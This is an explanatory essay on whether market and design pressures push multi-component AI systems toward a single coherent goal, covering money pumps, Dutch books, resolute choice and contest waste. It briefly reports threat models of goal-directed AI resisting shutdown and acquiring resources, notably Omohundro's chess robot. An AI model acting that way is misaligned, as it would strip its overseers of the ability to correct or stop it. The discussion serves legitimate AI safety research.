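# Competitive pressure on incoherent AI composites to unify their goals

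## The argument that competition pushes AI composites toward one goal

Many AI systems are composites of several models or services, called components, and no single component decides what the whole system does. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns a system that pursues one goal in everything it does and might resist shutdown or seize resources to achieve it. A composite need not have such a goal, which some writers on AI safety see as an advantage. Critics argue that builders and markets will push composites toward a single goal, whether or not anyone set out to build a system that has one, because components that work at cross purposes waste resources, outsiders can profit from the inconsistency, and rivals without it do better.

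A furniture maker's purchasing system might have three components. One chooses suppliers, and its engineers trained it to favour firms that deliver on time. Another forecasts timber prices. The third approves or rejects orders to keep monthly spending under a ceiling. Together they determine what the company buys, from whom and at what price, but no part of the software ranks those joint results. If the forecaster predicts in March that timber will cost more in April, the supplier component might reserve a large order and pay a deposit. If the budget component then rejects the order because it would exceed March's ceiling, the company loses the deposit and buys the same timber in April at the higher price, even though each component did what its engineers trained it to do.

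### Preferences, bets and sure losses

In decision theory, a preference is a ranking of one option above another. In software, it amounts to a stable tendency to choose one option over another, such as supplier A over supplier B when both offer the same terms. A composite's tendencies may not form a ranking. For this reason, Grace (2021) leans toward the term "decision criteria" in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts. A rule for choosing between X and Y and another for choosing between Y and Z may not determine the choice between Z and X.

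Transitivity requires that a system which ranks supplier A above B, and B above C, also ranks A above C. If it ranks C above A, its preferences form a cycle. Completeness requires that, for every pair of options, the system either ranks one above the other or treats the two as exactly equal. If its preferences are incomplete, some pairs are neither ranked nor equal, and adding a small bonus to one option can reveal such a pair. If the purchasing system treats oak from A and walnut from B as equal, a dollar off the oak will make it choose the oak. If it has no ranking of the two, it may still not prefer the oak after the discount. The philosopher Elliott Thornley illustrates the test in *There are no coherence theorems* with a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who cannot rank the two may well remain unable to when the egg comes with a dollar bill.

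An expected-utility maximiser gives every outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Suppose the furniture maker scores cheap timber on time at 10, expensive timber on time at 6 and late timber at 0. Supplier A is expensive and delivers on time nine times in ten, which gives 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.4. Supplier B is cheap and delivers on time six times in ten, which gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the maximiser orders from B. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that expected-utility maximisation can represent a system's preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence requires that a system that prefers X to Y still prefer X when both options are mixed with the same chance of the same third outcome. Continuity requires that when Y ranks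 between X and Z, the system prefer some gamble on X and Z to Y, and prefer Y to some other gamble on them.

The usual argument that a system is worse off for breaking these conditions is that it can choose a dominated strategy, one that is worse by its own preferences than another available strategy. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay for the explanatory website Arbital, gives the example of Alice, who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. If she likes apples at all, she would have been better off making no trades, however she values apples against oranges.

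A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the system, that leaves it with what it started with, but less money. In Yudkowsky's example, a diner prefers pineapple pizza to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. The diner pays a penny to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom for free, and ends up with mushroom again, a penny poorer.

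A Dutch book exploits a system's beliefs through a set of bets, each acceptable to the system, that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose the forecaster quotes prices for two tickets, one that pays $1 if timber rises by April and one that pays $1 if it does not, and will buy or sell at those prices. If it quotes 40 and 50 cents, a trader can buy both tickets for 90 cents and collect a dollar either way. If it quotes 60 and 70 cents, the trader can sell it both for $1.30 and pay out a dollar. Only prices that sum to a dollar prevent a guaranteed loss. Thornley points out that Dutch book arguments constrain a system's beliefs but not its preferences, so a purchasing system with a flawless forecaster could still switch between suppliers in a cycle.

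A system is coherent if its choices and beliefs fit together, so that no sequence of trades or bets guarantees it a loss. An outsider exploits a system by profiting from its inconsistency without taking any risk.

### Coherence, unity and danger

A composite has a unified goal when all its choices serve a single ranking of outcomes. Avoiding sure losses is not enough. For example, the furniture maker could add a rule that bars the system from changing supplier twice on the same order. This patch might stop a cycle from costing money, but it would remove only one inconsistency, and the supplier, forecasting and budget components would still have separate goals, each with its own measure of success.

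A system with a unified goal is also not necessarily dangerous. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) lists systems that meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions trivially: one that takes no actions, one that values all outcomes equally, and any system that acts only once and so cannot contradict itself. Drexler also expects perverse interactions among AI services to be routine, so a system can be dangerous without a unified goal. For example, a purchasing system with no goal of its own could empty the company's accounts through a series of orders that no component would have placed alone. Someone who shows that composites will stop making cycles of trades that lose money must still show that they will acquire a single goal and that this goal will be of a worrying kind.

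### Drexler's case that composites need no single goal

K. Eric Drexler's report, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a future in which many AI services, including services that develop new services, together perform any task at a superhuman level without any one agent in charge. In informal discussions of AI safety, Drexler had met the assumption that one can, or even must, treat a group of rational AI agents as a single larger agent. He argues against this assumption in Section 6, calling the case for it "extraordinarily weak".

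Drexler grants that each service may well be rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, and that it is reasonable to regard this as a condition for doing its job optimally. But it doesn't follow that the whole system is rational in that sense, because there is no canonical way to combine several agents' utilities into one. Game theory also shows that rational agents who interact can fail to reach even a Pareto-optimal outcome, one in which no agent can be made better off without making another worse off. The furniture maker would still lose its deposit even if all three of its components perfectly maximised their own scores.

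He also thinks that some of the conflict is useful. Services can compete for a task, or one can propose actions and another criticise them, and for the client these uncooperative interactions are "features, not bugs". His example is the generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images, for example, and another tries to tell them from real ones, so that each improves the other. The services also need not collude. A fixed function, such as a translation model that maps one string of text to another, cannot negotiate or adapt its behaviour to another component's purpose. A client can also consult either a service or its competitor, and modelling them all as a single entity leaves out this option.

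At the end of section 6, Drexler concedes that services could in principle combine into a unitary agent. Because evolution produced powerful agents from lesser ones, he considers the unintended emergence of problematic agent behaviour a real concern. Just before this section, he accepts that others have argued persuasively that a rational, mind-like superintelligence is an attractor, a design toward which nearby designs tend to move, but he questions how many designs are near enough. His critics can accept nearly all of section 6, which argues that composites need not have one goal, and still disagree with him because they argue that composites without one will not last.

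### The critics' argument in five premises

No single critic sets the whole argument out in terms of composites. Put together from several works, it runs as follows:

1. Incoherence wastes resources. When components' choices do not fit together, the composite gives up things it could have had.
2. Incoherence invites exploitation. Outsiders who find the inconsistency can take money from the composite at no risk to themselves.
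3. Rivals without the inconsistency win. They get more from the same resources, and customers and capital move to them.
4. Repair follows. The composite, or the people who build it, remove the inconsistency to stop the losses.
5. Repair leads to unity. Once enough inconsistencies are gone, all of the composite's choices serve a single ranking of outcomes.

The premises can fail separately. A furniture maker may know that its purchasing system sometimes loses a deposit, and decide that its engineers should work on other things. Premise 1 would then be true and premise 4 false. Premise 5 matters most for safety, because if patches are enough, competition could remove every sure loss and leave the components' goals as separate as before. Integrated systems could also win by working better, as the AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah have argued against Drexler. That route to unity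 does not depend on sure losses.

### Where the argument came from

The argument is older than Drexler's report. Steve Omohundro, whose company Self-Aware Systems was working on self-improving AI, wanted a reason to expect AI systems of any design to behave like the rational agents of economics textbooks. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, observed that the standard derivations begin with axioms, which an AI system that had evolved in some complicated way might not obey. He thought a stronger argument would show that disobeying the axioms leaves a system worse off. He therefore based his argument on "vulnerabilities", meaning anything that uses up a system's space, time, matter or free energy with no benefit from the system's own perspective. For example, an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will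 keep driving around the bay without gaining anything. He claimed that a system with no vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent.

Omohundro did not expect competition alone to remove every irrationality. He had once watched a bird attack its own reflection in a car bumper for hours, and return every day for a month. Natural selection would remove this habit only where birds lived among such bumpers. A self-improving system, by contrast, would search for vulnerabilities it had not yet encountered. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, makes the same point about markets. Adversaries have an incentive to find irrationalities and profit from them, but economic and evolutionary pressures act only on behaviour that competitors are currently exploiting. Omohundro also said in the talk that irrationality in a whole system often comes from a conflict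 between two or more "local rationalities" among its parts. The furniture maker's lost deposit is a small example of such a conflict.

The talk summarised "The Basic AI Drives", a paper that Omohundro (2007) had posted online the previous November and that appeared in print in 2008. The paper argues that having a single goal can make an AI dangerous. A robot whose only goal is to win chess games can't win any while switched off, so it will act to prevent anyone from switching it off. It will also try to acquire more resources, because they allow it to play more chess.

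Yudkowsky credits Omohundro with the circular journey, and *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) takes the reasoning much further, including to choices about risk. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, yet also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair preceded by a coin flip that the person must win to get either option. Someone with both preferences will pay a penny to switch to the $5 million gamble before the coin lands and, if they win the flip, another penny to switch back to the $1 million.

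Another extension gives premise 5 its best support. A hospital administrator with $100 million wants only to save as many lives as possible. The options include a dialysis machine at $100,000 that saves 3 lives, a liver transplant at $1 million that saves 1, and hygiene training for nurses at $10,000 that saves an expected 100. Unless the administrator's choices fit a single price per life, spending the same money differently would save more people (with allowances for options too large for the budget). The same reasoning applies when the administrator values several things. If the trade-offs between saving children and saving the old don't fit a consistent rate, the same money could save more of one group and no fewer of the other.

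Suppose the furniture maker's supplier component pays $500 to avoid a day's delay, while its budget component rejects a $200 charge that would also avoid one. The company could move money between the two and get more punctual deliveries for the same spending. To capture every such gain, all the components must trade money against delay at the same rate, and they must also agree on rates for everything else the company values. A full set of consistent rates is very close to a single goal. But the hospital has an administrator who cares about all the lives at stake, while a composite may have no component that notices when the company misses something that would be a gain by its own standards. Yudkowsky describes his demonstrations as intuitive arguments and leaves the proofs to the mathematical literature.

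### How the incentives could act

A proof that incoherent systems lose money does not change any system by itself, but Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a companion essay by Yudkowsky, describes how the losses might prompt change. An agent that spends $150 on taxis and ends up where it started may recognise the waste and change its behaviour, or its programmers may decide they would rather not pay for the taxis. Either response requires only a visible loss, not an objection to irrationality as such. Grace sorts the possibilities into three routes: the system reforms itself, its makers reform it, or coherent competitors have an advantage over it.

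To illustrate self-reform, Grace imagines an assistant program that offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 for roughly what $5 would have bought. If the program prefers that the user have more money, it has a reason to change its policy. Self-reform is the hardest route to apply to composites. No part of the purchasing system ranks the joint results, so no part has the assistant's reason to save the dollar. Grace does offer an analogy with groups, in which a couple sit in a parked car because one wants to go to the mountains and the other to the sea. We would expect them to agree eventually and drive off. But they can settle the matter by talking, which Drexler's fixed functions can't do. A composite of such functions would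 reform itself only if its engineers added a component that could detect conflicts and change the other components.

The makers can reform a system without this ability, since the furniture company's accountants can see the lost deposits. But their reforms lead to a slightly different result, as Grace's example shows. Suppose you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI system buys one for $15 because it consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays. The system is coherent, but you will still want to change it because the two of you together could have done better. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which Grace is the primary author, adds that when makers do the reforming, it is less clear that coherence gives them any motive beyond wanting the system to match their own preferences. A company that itself wants reliability, thrift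 and good timing, with no fixed way to trade them off, may have its engineers fix only the worst conflicts.

Displacement by rivals works even if nobody notices the flaw. A competitor whose system loses no deposits can sell its tables for less and take the customers. Grace works out only self-reform in detail, and says she expects the other two routes to be similar but has not thought them through. For composites, those two routes probably account for most of the pressure toward a single goal.

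### Which premises the replies dispute

Drexler's remarks on useful conflict count against premise 1. Grace gives the opposing example of two people who keep swapping the driver's seat and want to go to different places. They cover less ground in any direction than either would alone. Both can be right, because the effect of a conflict depends on when it happens. A budget component that rejects an order before the deposit goes out works as a filter, and the company may have bought it for that purpose. Rejecting the same order a day later, after the deposit has gone out, is wasteful.

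In his companion essay, Yudkowsky identifies weak points in premises 2 and 4. Some inconsistencies may do a system no damage, in which case outsiders cannot exploit them and removing them is not worth even a little computing power. Perfect coherence requires more computation than any real system can perform, so he claims only that people will be unable to predict large incoherences in a highly optimised agent. He also allows that someone might build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on a great deal of hardware, with little pressure toward coherence.

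AI Impacts challenges premise 4 most directly, setting out roughly what must be true before a system repairs itself. The system must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may lie in a logical relation among all its preferences. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority. The prospect of loss must also move the system toward coherence, though the system could equally infer that losing the money was fine because the loss was equivalent to a set of exchanges that were each good. Finally, the system must be able to change its own preferences. A composite without a component that oversees the rest could fail all of these conditions, and AI Impacts allows that the pressure may act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant". Omohundro's bird example raises a similar problem for premise 3, since rivals gain nothing from a flaw that no situation exposes.

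Drexler's point about combining utilities is one objection to premise 5. Another is Thornley's argument that a system with incomplete preferences can avoid money pumps without becoming an expected-utility maximiser.

Shah's best-known objection is to the inference from unity to danger, not to any of the five premises. Any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that twitches on the ground maximises one that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else, and a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home may simply have wanted to visit. If coherence permits every behaviour, it cannot by itself imply threatening behaviour. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Ngo broadly agreed with Shah but thought the issue was more complex.

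Grace accepts the logic but denies that it settles what to expect. The robot's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs actually at work inside it, not on whether an outsider can rationalise its twitching, and if those preferences and beliefs conflict, the incentive to change them remains. She also thinks a system that reforms its preferences will usually end up with ones close to those it started with. A system that values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing some exact sequence of trades for its own sake. Once settled, it wastes less and so pursues its aims more forcefully. She presents these as plausible hypotheses and says that the strength of the pressure is unknown. She adds that the coherence arguments do not obviously apply to a system with nothing like preferences, although a mismatch with its makers'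 preferences, or competition for resources, would probably put much the same pressure on it.

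## How a composite with cyclic choices can be made to lose money

Components that each have consistent rankings can form a composite whose choices are cyclic. Suppose the furniture maker replaces its supplier component with three components that vote on every proposed change of supplier. The delivery component ranks three timber firms X, Y, Z, from best to worst. The price component ranks them Y, Z, X, and the quality component ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three components then prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of majority voting in the 18th century.

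If the company has a contract with Z, a broker who can reassign contracts could offer to switch the company to Y for $1, then to X for another $1, then back to Z for another $1. As long as the components that favour each switch value it at more than $1, a majority will vote for every offer.

| Offer | Delivery component | Price component | Quality component | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z to Y | for | for | against | $1 |
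| Y to X | for | against | for | $2 |
| X to Z | against | for | for | $3 |

Each lap costs $3 and leaves the company with the supplier it started with. If the components care about money at all, all three prefer the starting point to that result. If the broker had offered the whole lap as one package, all three would have rejected it.

Requiring a larger majority does not solve the problem. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz gives an example with a hundred options and a hundred criteria, in which each step of the cycle has 99 criteria in its favour. He also shows that a cycle can occur under a rule that approves a change only if some criterion favours it and none opposes it, provided the criteria ignore small differences. Suppose X delivers in 10 days, Z in 11 and Y in 12, and the delivery component ignores differences of a single day. It then prefers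 X to Y and is neutral about the other pairs. If the price component prefers Y to Z, the quality component prefers Z to X, and both are neutral about the other pairs, every move round the cycle has one vote in favour and none against.

A composite can also cycle without any voting. Many composites have a router, a component that passes each request to whichever other component should handle it. Suppose X is a domestic firm and Y and Z are foreign. The router sends comparisons between foreign firms to an import component, which prefers Y to Z, and all other comparisons to a general component, which ranks the firms Z, X, Y. Starting from Z, the import component pays to move to Y, and the general component pays to move to X and then back to Z. This takes only two components and one disagreement between them, about Y and Z. Rabinowicz describes the same situation in a marriage. A wife and husband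 share their assets but decide on different trades, and a trader can take money from them although neither has cyclic preferences. Both may know exactly what is going on, and each trade is still rational for whoever makes it. (Disagreements about probabilities can expose them in a similar way.)

A composite can also have cyclic choices if one component filters the options and another breaks ties. Suppose the quality component cannot tell grade 1 oak from grade 2, or grade 2 from grade 3, but can tell grade 1 from grade 3. When it finds no difference, the price component picks the cheaper wood. The composite switches from grade 1 to grade 2 and then to grade 3 to save money, then returns to grade 1 because the quality component can tell that grade 3 is worse. In Rabinowicz's example, people cross a lawn to save time. No single crossing does visible damage, but enough of them ruin the grass.

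### What an exploiter needs

The broker must know the cycle, and can discover it by asking the composite to compare the three suppliers two at a time. In philosophers' versions of the argument, the target has to know as much as the exploiter because, as Gustafsson (2022) explains in *Money-Pump Arguments*, losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. A real broker has an easier job than these exploiters, since the furniture maker loses the same $3 even when the broker knows more.

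The broker must also control the order of the offers and have the composite compare only two suppliers at a time. If the composite compares X, Y and Z together, each supplier gets one first-place vote, and a rule that breaks ties in favour of the current supplier would keep Z. Purchasing software that collects every bid before choosing might have a cycle in its pairwise votes for years without losing money to it. Other brokers could also interrupt the sequence or undercut the $1 fee.

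The broker can take a large sum only if trades are cheap and can be repeated many times. At $3 per lap of three trades, taking $3,000 from the company requires 3,000 trades. If reassigning a contract costs the broker $1.20 in paperwork, both sides lose money. Cycles are therefore likely to be most costly where software trades with software and a transaction costs almost nothing.

Finally, the simplest pump needs a target that keeps no record of its trades, or makes no use of one.

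### Keeping records and demanding a minimum gain

The furniture maker could add a log and a rule against returning to a supplier that it has paid to leave. The composite would then pay $2, reach X and refuse the last offer. This caps the loss at $2, but two of the three components would still rank Z above X, and the company had Z at the start, before it paid anything. The components would also need to share the log. In the router example, the import component receives one trade in each lap and the general component receives two, so neither could detect the cycle from its own records.

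The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* questions why a proof about rationality should rest on such restrictive assumptions, though it does not defend cyclic preferences. Gustafsson replies that only the options still open should affect a choice. When the broker makes the third offer, the company can no longer have Z for free, so the earlier payments are a sunk cost. If no more offers will follow, refusing this one leaves the company with a supplier that a majority ranks below Z, just to avoid completing a circle. If the broker intends to continue for a thousand laps, refusing saves almost $3,000. Whether or not it is a sound principle of rationality, refusing to complete a circle protects a company that does not know how many offers will come, and the company gives up little by doing so.

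Another defence is to trade only when the gain is large enough. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, another forum post, argues that a cycle is safe if the smallest possible payment is more than the agent would pay for any step. An exploiter might try charging $1 with a tiny probability instead, but would need a physical device that produces so small a probability. Gustafsson, by contrast, assumes that anyone who prefers one option to another must be willing to pay some amount for it, however small.

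For a company, the size of the threshold matters more than the size of the smallest coin. Suppose the composite accepts a move only if it is worth at least $5 more than the fee. It then loses nothing on a cycle in which each step is worth $3. If each step is worth $20, the broker can charge $15 a step, or $45 a lap. The threshold also makes the composite reject real improvements worth less than $5, and raising it to deal with larger cycles makes the composite reject more of them.

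### Pumps that work on agents that look ahead

A composite could also work out where a series of offers leads before accepting any of them. The usual method is backward induction, which means predicting the response to the last offer, using that prediction to judge the offer before it, and so on back to the first. Suppose the composite knows that the broker will make the three offers in order and leave at the first refusal. It would accept the last offer, because a majority prefers Z to X. Accepting the second would therefore lead to Z at a total cost of $3, while refusing it would leave the company with Y for $1. The composite prefers Y to Z and would pay less for it, so it would refuse the second offer. The first offer then amounts to Y for $1, so the composite accepts it and pays only once.

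Rabinowicz argued in 1995 that foresight protects an agent with cyclic preferences, but in the autumn of 1997 he found a pump that works even on an agent with foresight. If the composite refuses an offer, the broker now repeats it instead of leaving, up to a total of three offers. The composite will accept whatever offer comes last. Accepting any earlier offer means it will finish one step further round the cycle than if it refuses, and it always prefers to be one step further round. If it refuses the first offer, it can predict that it will accept the other two and finish with X for $2. If it accepts, it will finish with Z for $3, which it prefers. It therefore makes all three trades, even though it foresees the result. Rabinowicz proves that this works for any number of options and laps, as long as the fees never grow large enough to reverse a preference.

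The usual objection to this pump concerns backward induction. To predict what it would do after refusing the first offer, the composite must assume that it would keep choosing rationally after making what it considers a mistake. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids the objection with the Upfront Money Pump. The broker first asks for $1 to go away and leave the company with Z. If the composite refuses, the broker offers a free swap of Z for X, and if it refuses again, a free swap of Z for Y. Accepting any offer ends the dealings.

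At the last offer, the composite would take Y. The second offer is therefore a choice between X and Y, and it would take X. The first offer is then a choice between keeping Z for $1 and ending up with X, so the composite pays the dollar. Backward induction recommends ending the dealings at every offer, so the composite has to trust its own rationality only at points it could reach without a mistake.

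Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend the scheme so that the target pays over $1 million in a single transaction for something it already had. They assume that one extra cent never reverses a preference between neighbouring options, however much those options cost. The broker would have to plan for about 100 million possible offers, and the furniture maker's budget component would block the payment anyway. This version is better evidence about the logic of cyclic preferences than about how much a company could lose.

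The Upfront Money Pump does not work on a shortsighted composite. Because it considers each offer by itself, it would refuse to pay for a supplier it already has, refuse to swap Z for X, and then accept Y without paying. The broker therefore has to know how the composite decides as well as what it prefers. Repeating the offers is safer for the broker, because doing so takes $3 from both shortsighted and farsighted composites.

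Tom Dougherty proposed a pump that depends even less on how the target reasons, which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe in an appendix. Suppose the company holds one load of timber from each supplier, and the broker offers to replace a load from Z with one from Y, a load from Y with one from X, and a load from X with one from Z, for $1 each. Each swap is an improvement whatever the composite does about the other two, so looking ahead gives it no reason to refuse any of them. After all three swaps, it again has one load from each supplier, but $3 less. The order of the offers does not matter. The pump works only if the goods come in interchangeable units and the value of another load does not depend on how many the company already has. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that each choice must have no effect on later ones. Timber might meet these conditions better than most goods.

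A cycle can also make a composite turn down free money, as Rabinowicz showed in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (2001). Suppose the broker offers the company $1 to move from Z to X, another $1 to move from X to Y, and a third to move from Y back to Z, but leaves at the first refusal. If the company accepted all three offers, it would end up where it started with $3 more. But a majority opposes each move, and the company can predict that it would refuse the third offer and therefore the second, so it refuses the first and gets nothing. Nobody has exploited the company, but a rival with consistent preferences would have earned the $3.

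### Committing to a plan

All these schemes fail against a composite that considers every outcome the offers could lead to, picks one, and follows the plan that leads there. Edward McClennen developed this policy and calls it resolute choice. To use it, the composite must be able to choose from the full set of options even though its pairwise choices form a cycle. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if such a choice is possible and vicious if it is not. The furniture maker's cycle is benign if the voting rule breaks three-way ties in favour of the current supplier.

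It is hard to explain why the agent would keep to the plan when it would rather take the next offer. Gustafsson examines six answers and rejects them all. An agent that follows the plan against its own preferences is choosing irrationally at that moment. One that changes its preferences to suit the plan avoids exploitation, but only by giving up the preferences being criticized. An agent might become unable to deviate, but Gustafsson thinks it implausible that humans can do this. He adds that such a commitment would be an extra option at the start and could have a price. In two further answers, the agent cares about steadfastness itself, but he sees no reason to care about a past plan once the reasons for it are gone. In the last, the agent keeps to a plan unless it prefers to deviate, which gives no protection against the Upfront Money Pump.

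Some of these objections are weaker for software. The furniture maker's engineers can write code that prevents the company from changing supplier before the end of the year, and doubts about human ability do not apply to that code. But the lock would also keep the company with Z if X halved its prices in June.

Rabinowicz (2014) argues in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* that money pumps and Dutch books work only on agents that decide on each offer separately. An agent that decided on all the offers together would see that it is better off refusing them all. Deciding jointly is fairly easy when the offers arrive at once, but it can be demanding and inconvenient when they are spread over time. He therefore treats consistency as a conditional requirement, which applies if an agent is going to make its decisions separately.

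Most composites fit that description, because dividing decisions among components is the reason for building them. Their builders can prevent the losses by making the separate choices consistent, or by adding a component that approves sequences of trades as a whole. The second option centralises some decisions, but the delivery, price and quality components could keep their own rankings. If adding that component is cheap enough, losses from money pumps give the builders little reason to unify the components' goals.

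Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden raise a broader objection. In *On money pumps* (2001), they define invulnerability to money pumps formally, together with "maximal opportunism", which means, roughly, not passing up available gains. They show that behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. To derive a single ordering of options from maximal opportunism, they have to add two further conditions. This is compatible with Rabinowicz's pumps, which show that some ways of acting on cyclic preferences lose money. Cubitt and Sugden show that others do not, which weakens the inference from "nobody can pump this system" to "this system has one ranking". (Pumps aimed at unranked options raise separate questions.)

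### Measuring how much money a pump could extract

Economists have turned the money pump into a measure for ordinary purchase records, with no broker involved. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) begins with an example of two goods and two periods. To adapt it to the furniture maker, suppose a board of oak costs $1 and a board of walnut $2 in March, and the prices swap in April. The company buys one oak and two walnut boards in March, then two oak and one walnut in April, spending $5 each time. In each month, the other month's bundle would have cost $4. A trader with some stock could sell the company the bundle it wants each month and replace it with the other bundle, making $1 each time. After two months, the trader would have the same stock as before and $2 of the company's $10.

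With more purchases, the trader looks for the most profitable way to reorder them. If p(t) is the list of prices at purchase t and x(t) is the bundle bought, a reordering σ that buys bundle x(σ(t)) at those prices earns

Σ p(t) · (x(t) − x(σ(t))),

summed over all purchases. The largest value across all reorderings is the total money pump. It is also the sum the company could have saved by buying the same bundles in a different order.

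Lanier and colleagues prove that this total equals two other measures of inefficiency, each the smallest figure that any well-behaved utility function gives. The first is how much the buyer overspent to reach its total utility. The second is how much utility it wasted, where utility means the value of the goods in dollars minus what they cost. An auditor can therefore compute a composite's minimum loss from its purchase records without knowing anything about its goals. If the composite was supposed to serve a particular goal, the real loss may be larger.

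They also show that an exploiter needs less information than the requirements for a pump suggest. A trader who knows only how often each price and each bundle occurs can earn the same long-run average per period as one who foresees every purchase. The trader does not have to control the order of the company's choices, but it must be able to store goods and supply whatever the company asks for.

Earlier measures are based on particular cycles. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) computed the money extractable from violations of consistency in a panel of households' food purchases. They found many violations, but most would have yielded little money, and they could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational. *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, by Apesteguia and Ballester, surveys older indices, including the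 number of violations and the size of the largest consistent subset of the data. Counting violations would have made these households look much worse than the sums at stake suggest. Food shoppers are not AI composites, but premise 2 also depends on the amount of money at stake, since a hundred cycles worth a cent each attract less exploitation than one worth $1,000.

Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013), in a comment on Echenique and colleagues' paper, showed that finding the mean or median sum across all cycles is computationally impractical for large datasets, including supermarket scanner data. They proposed using the maximum and minimum instead, which a computer can find efficiently. The total money pump is at least as large as either the average or the maximum for a single cycle, because it covers the whole record and a wider range of behaviour. Some of that behaviour is consistent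 with maximising ordinary utility under a budget, so a positive total does not prove that the buyer's preferences are cyclic.

Such a loss also does not prove that the components have conflicting goals. Lanier and colleagues study a buyer that has one stable utility function but acts on out-of-date prices. The buyer can lose money to a trader month after month, and with enough data the researchers can recover its utility function from its mistaken purchases. The furniture maker's composite might lose $2 on oak and walnut only because its supplier component reads last month's price list. Fixing the data feed would then end the loss without changing any component's goal.

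## Waste when components work against each other

A composite can lose money even if no broker or other outsider profits from it. Grace's two drivers, who want to go to different places and keep swapping seats, waste their own petrol. Suppose they drive for eight hours at 60 kilometres an hour and swap every hour. If one heads north and the other south, they cover 480 kilometres and finish where they began. If one heads north and the other east, they finish 240 kilometres north and 240 kilometres east of home. Driving north-east all day would have taken them about 340 kilometres in each direction on the same petrol, so taking turns leaves both of them worse off even though their destinations are only partly opposed.

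Grace's other example is a company that cycles through three chief executives who evaluate everything differently. One week the company tries to expand into textiles, and the next it tries to cut everything outside its central business. Each new policy undoes part of the last one, which wastes a great deal of effort even if the executives aren't scheming against each other. Components can also undo each other's work at the same time, rather than in turn as the executives do.

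### Heating and cooling the same room

Suppose the furniture maker keeps timber and glue in one storeroom. A heating component aims for 22°C to keep the timber dry, and a cooling component aims for 20°C to protect the glue. The heater supplies 1 kilowatt of heat for every degree below 22, and the cooler removes 1 kilowatt for every degree above 20. On a day when it is 21°C outside, the room settles at 21°C, as it would with both machines off, while the heater adds 1 kilowatt of heat and the cooler removes it. If the cooler uses a third of a kilowatt of electricity to do so, the two machines use 32 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs $4.80 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

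Many controllers instead keep raising their output for as long as the temperature is off target. Two of these would escalate until the weaker machine reached its limit. If the cooler can remove at most 4 kilowatts, it runs at full power while the heater replaces those 4 kilowatts and holds the room at 22°C. The bill rises to about $19 a day. It would be nearly as high if the targets differed by only a tenth of a degree, because the waste depends almost entirely on the weaker machine's capacity.

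The electricity company charges its normal price and exploits nobody. An auditor looking for cycles in the furniture maker's purchases would find none. If the storeroom uses the same amount of electricity every day whatever the price, the total money pump in its bills is zero, because buying the same quantities in a different order would save nothing. To find the waste, someone has to look inside the composite and see both machines running.

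The repair is easy once someone does. If the engineers swap the two targets, so that the heater starts below 20°C and the cooler above 22°C, neither machine runs at 21°C and they never run together. The patched software still doesn't rank dry timber against fresh glue.

### Competing for a shared budget

Components can also waste resources by competing for them. Suppose the furniture maker has $1,000 a month left after routine orders, and an allocating component gives all of it to either the delivery component or the price component. Each can strengthen its case by spending money on computing time to produce longer reports and more forecasts. The economist Gordon Tullock modelled such contests in 1980 as a lottery in which a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A component that spends $100 against a rival's $300 has a one in four chance of winning.

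If component i spends e(i), all the contestants together spend E, and the prize is worth V, the component's expected gain is

V · e(i)/E − e(i).

Another dollar is worth spending as long as it adds more than a dollar to the expected prize. Spending therefore stops rising when V · (E − e(i))/E² = 1. With n identical contestants, each spends E/n, and substituting this into the condition gives

E = V · (n − 1)/n.

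Two components competing for $1,000 spend $250 each, wasting a total equal to half the prize. Neither can do better by changing its spending while the other's stays the same. If one raised its spending to $400, it would win 62 per cent of the time, but its expected gain would fall from $250 to $215. If it cut its spending to $100, its expected gain would fall to $186.

| Contestants | Each spends | Total spent | Expected gain for each |
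|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250 | $500 | $250 |
| 3 | $222 | $667 | $111 |
| 5 | $160 | $800 | $40 |
| 10 | $90 | $900 | $10 |

If the allocator had tossed a coin, each of the two components would have had an expected gain of $500. Corchón's *The theory of contests* points out that identical contestants would all be better off if someone banned the contest, since each spends resources only to keep the chance of winning it would have had anyway.

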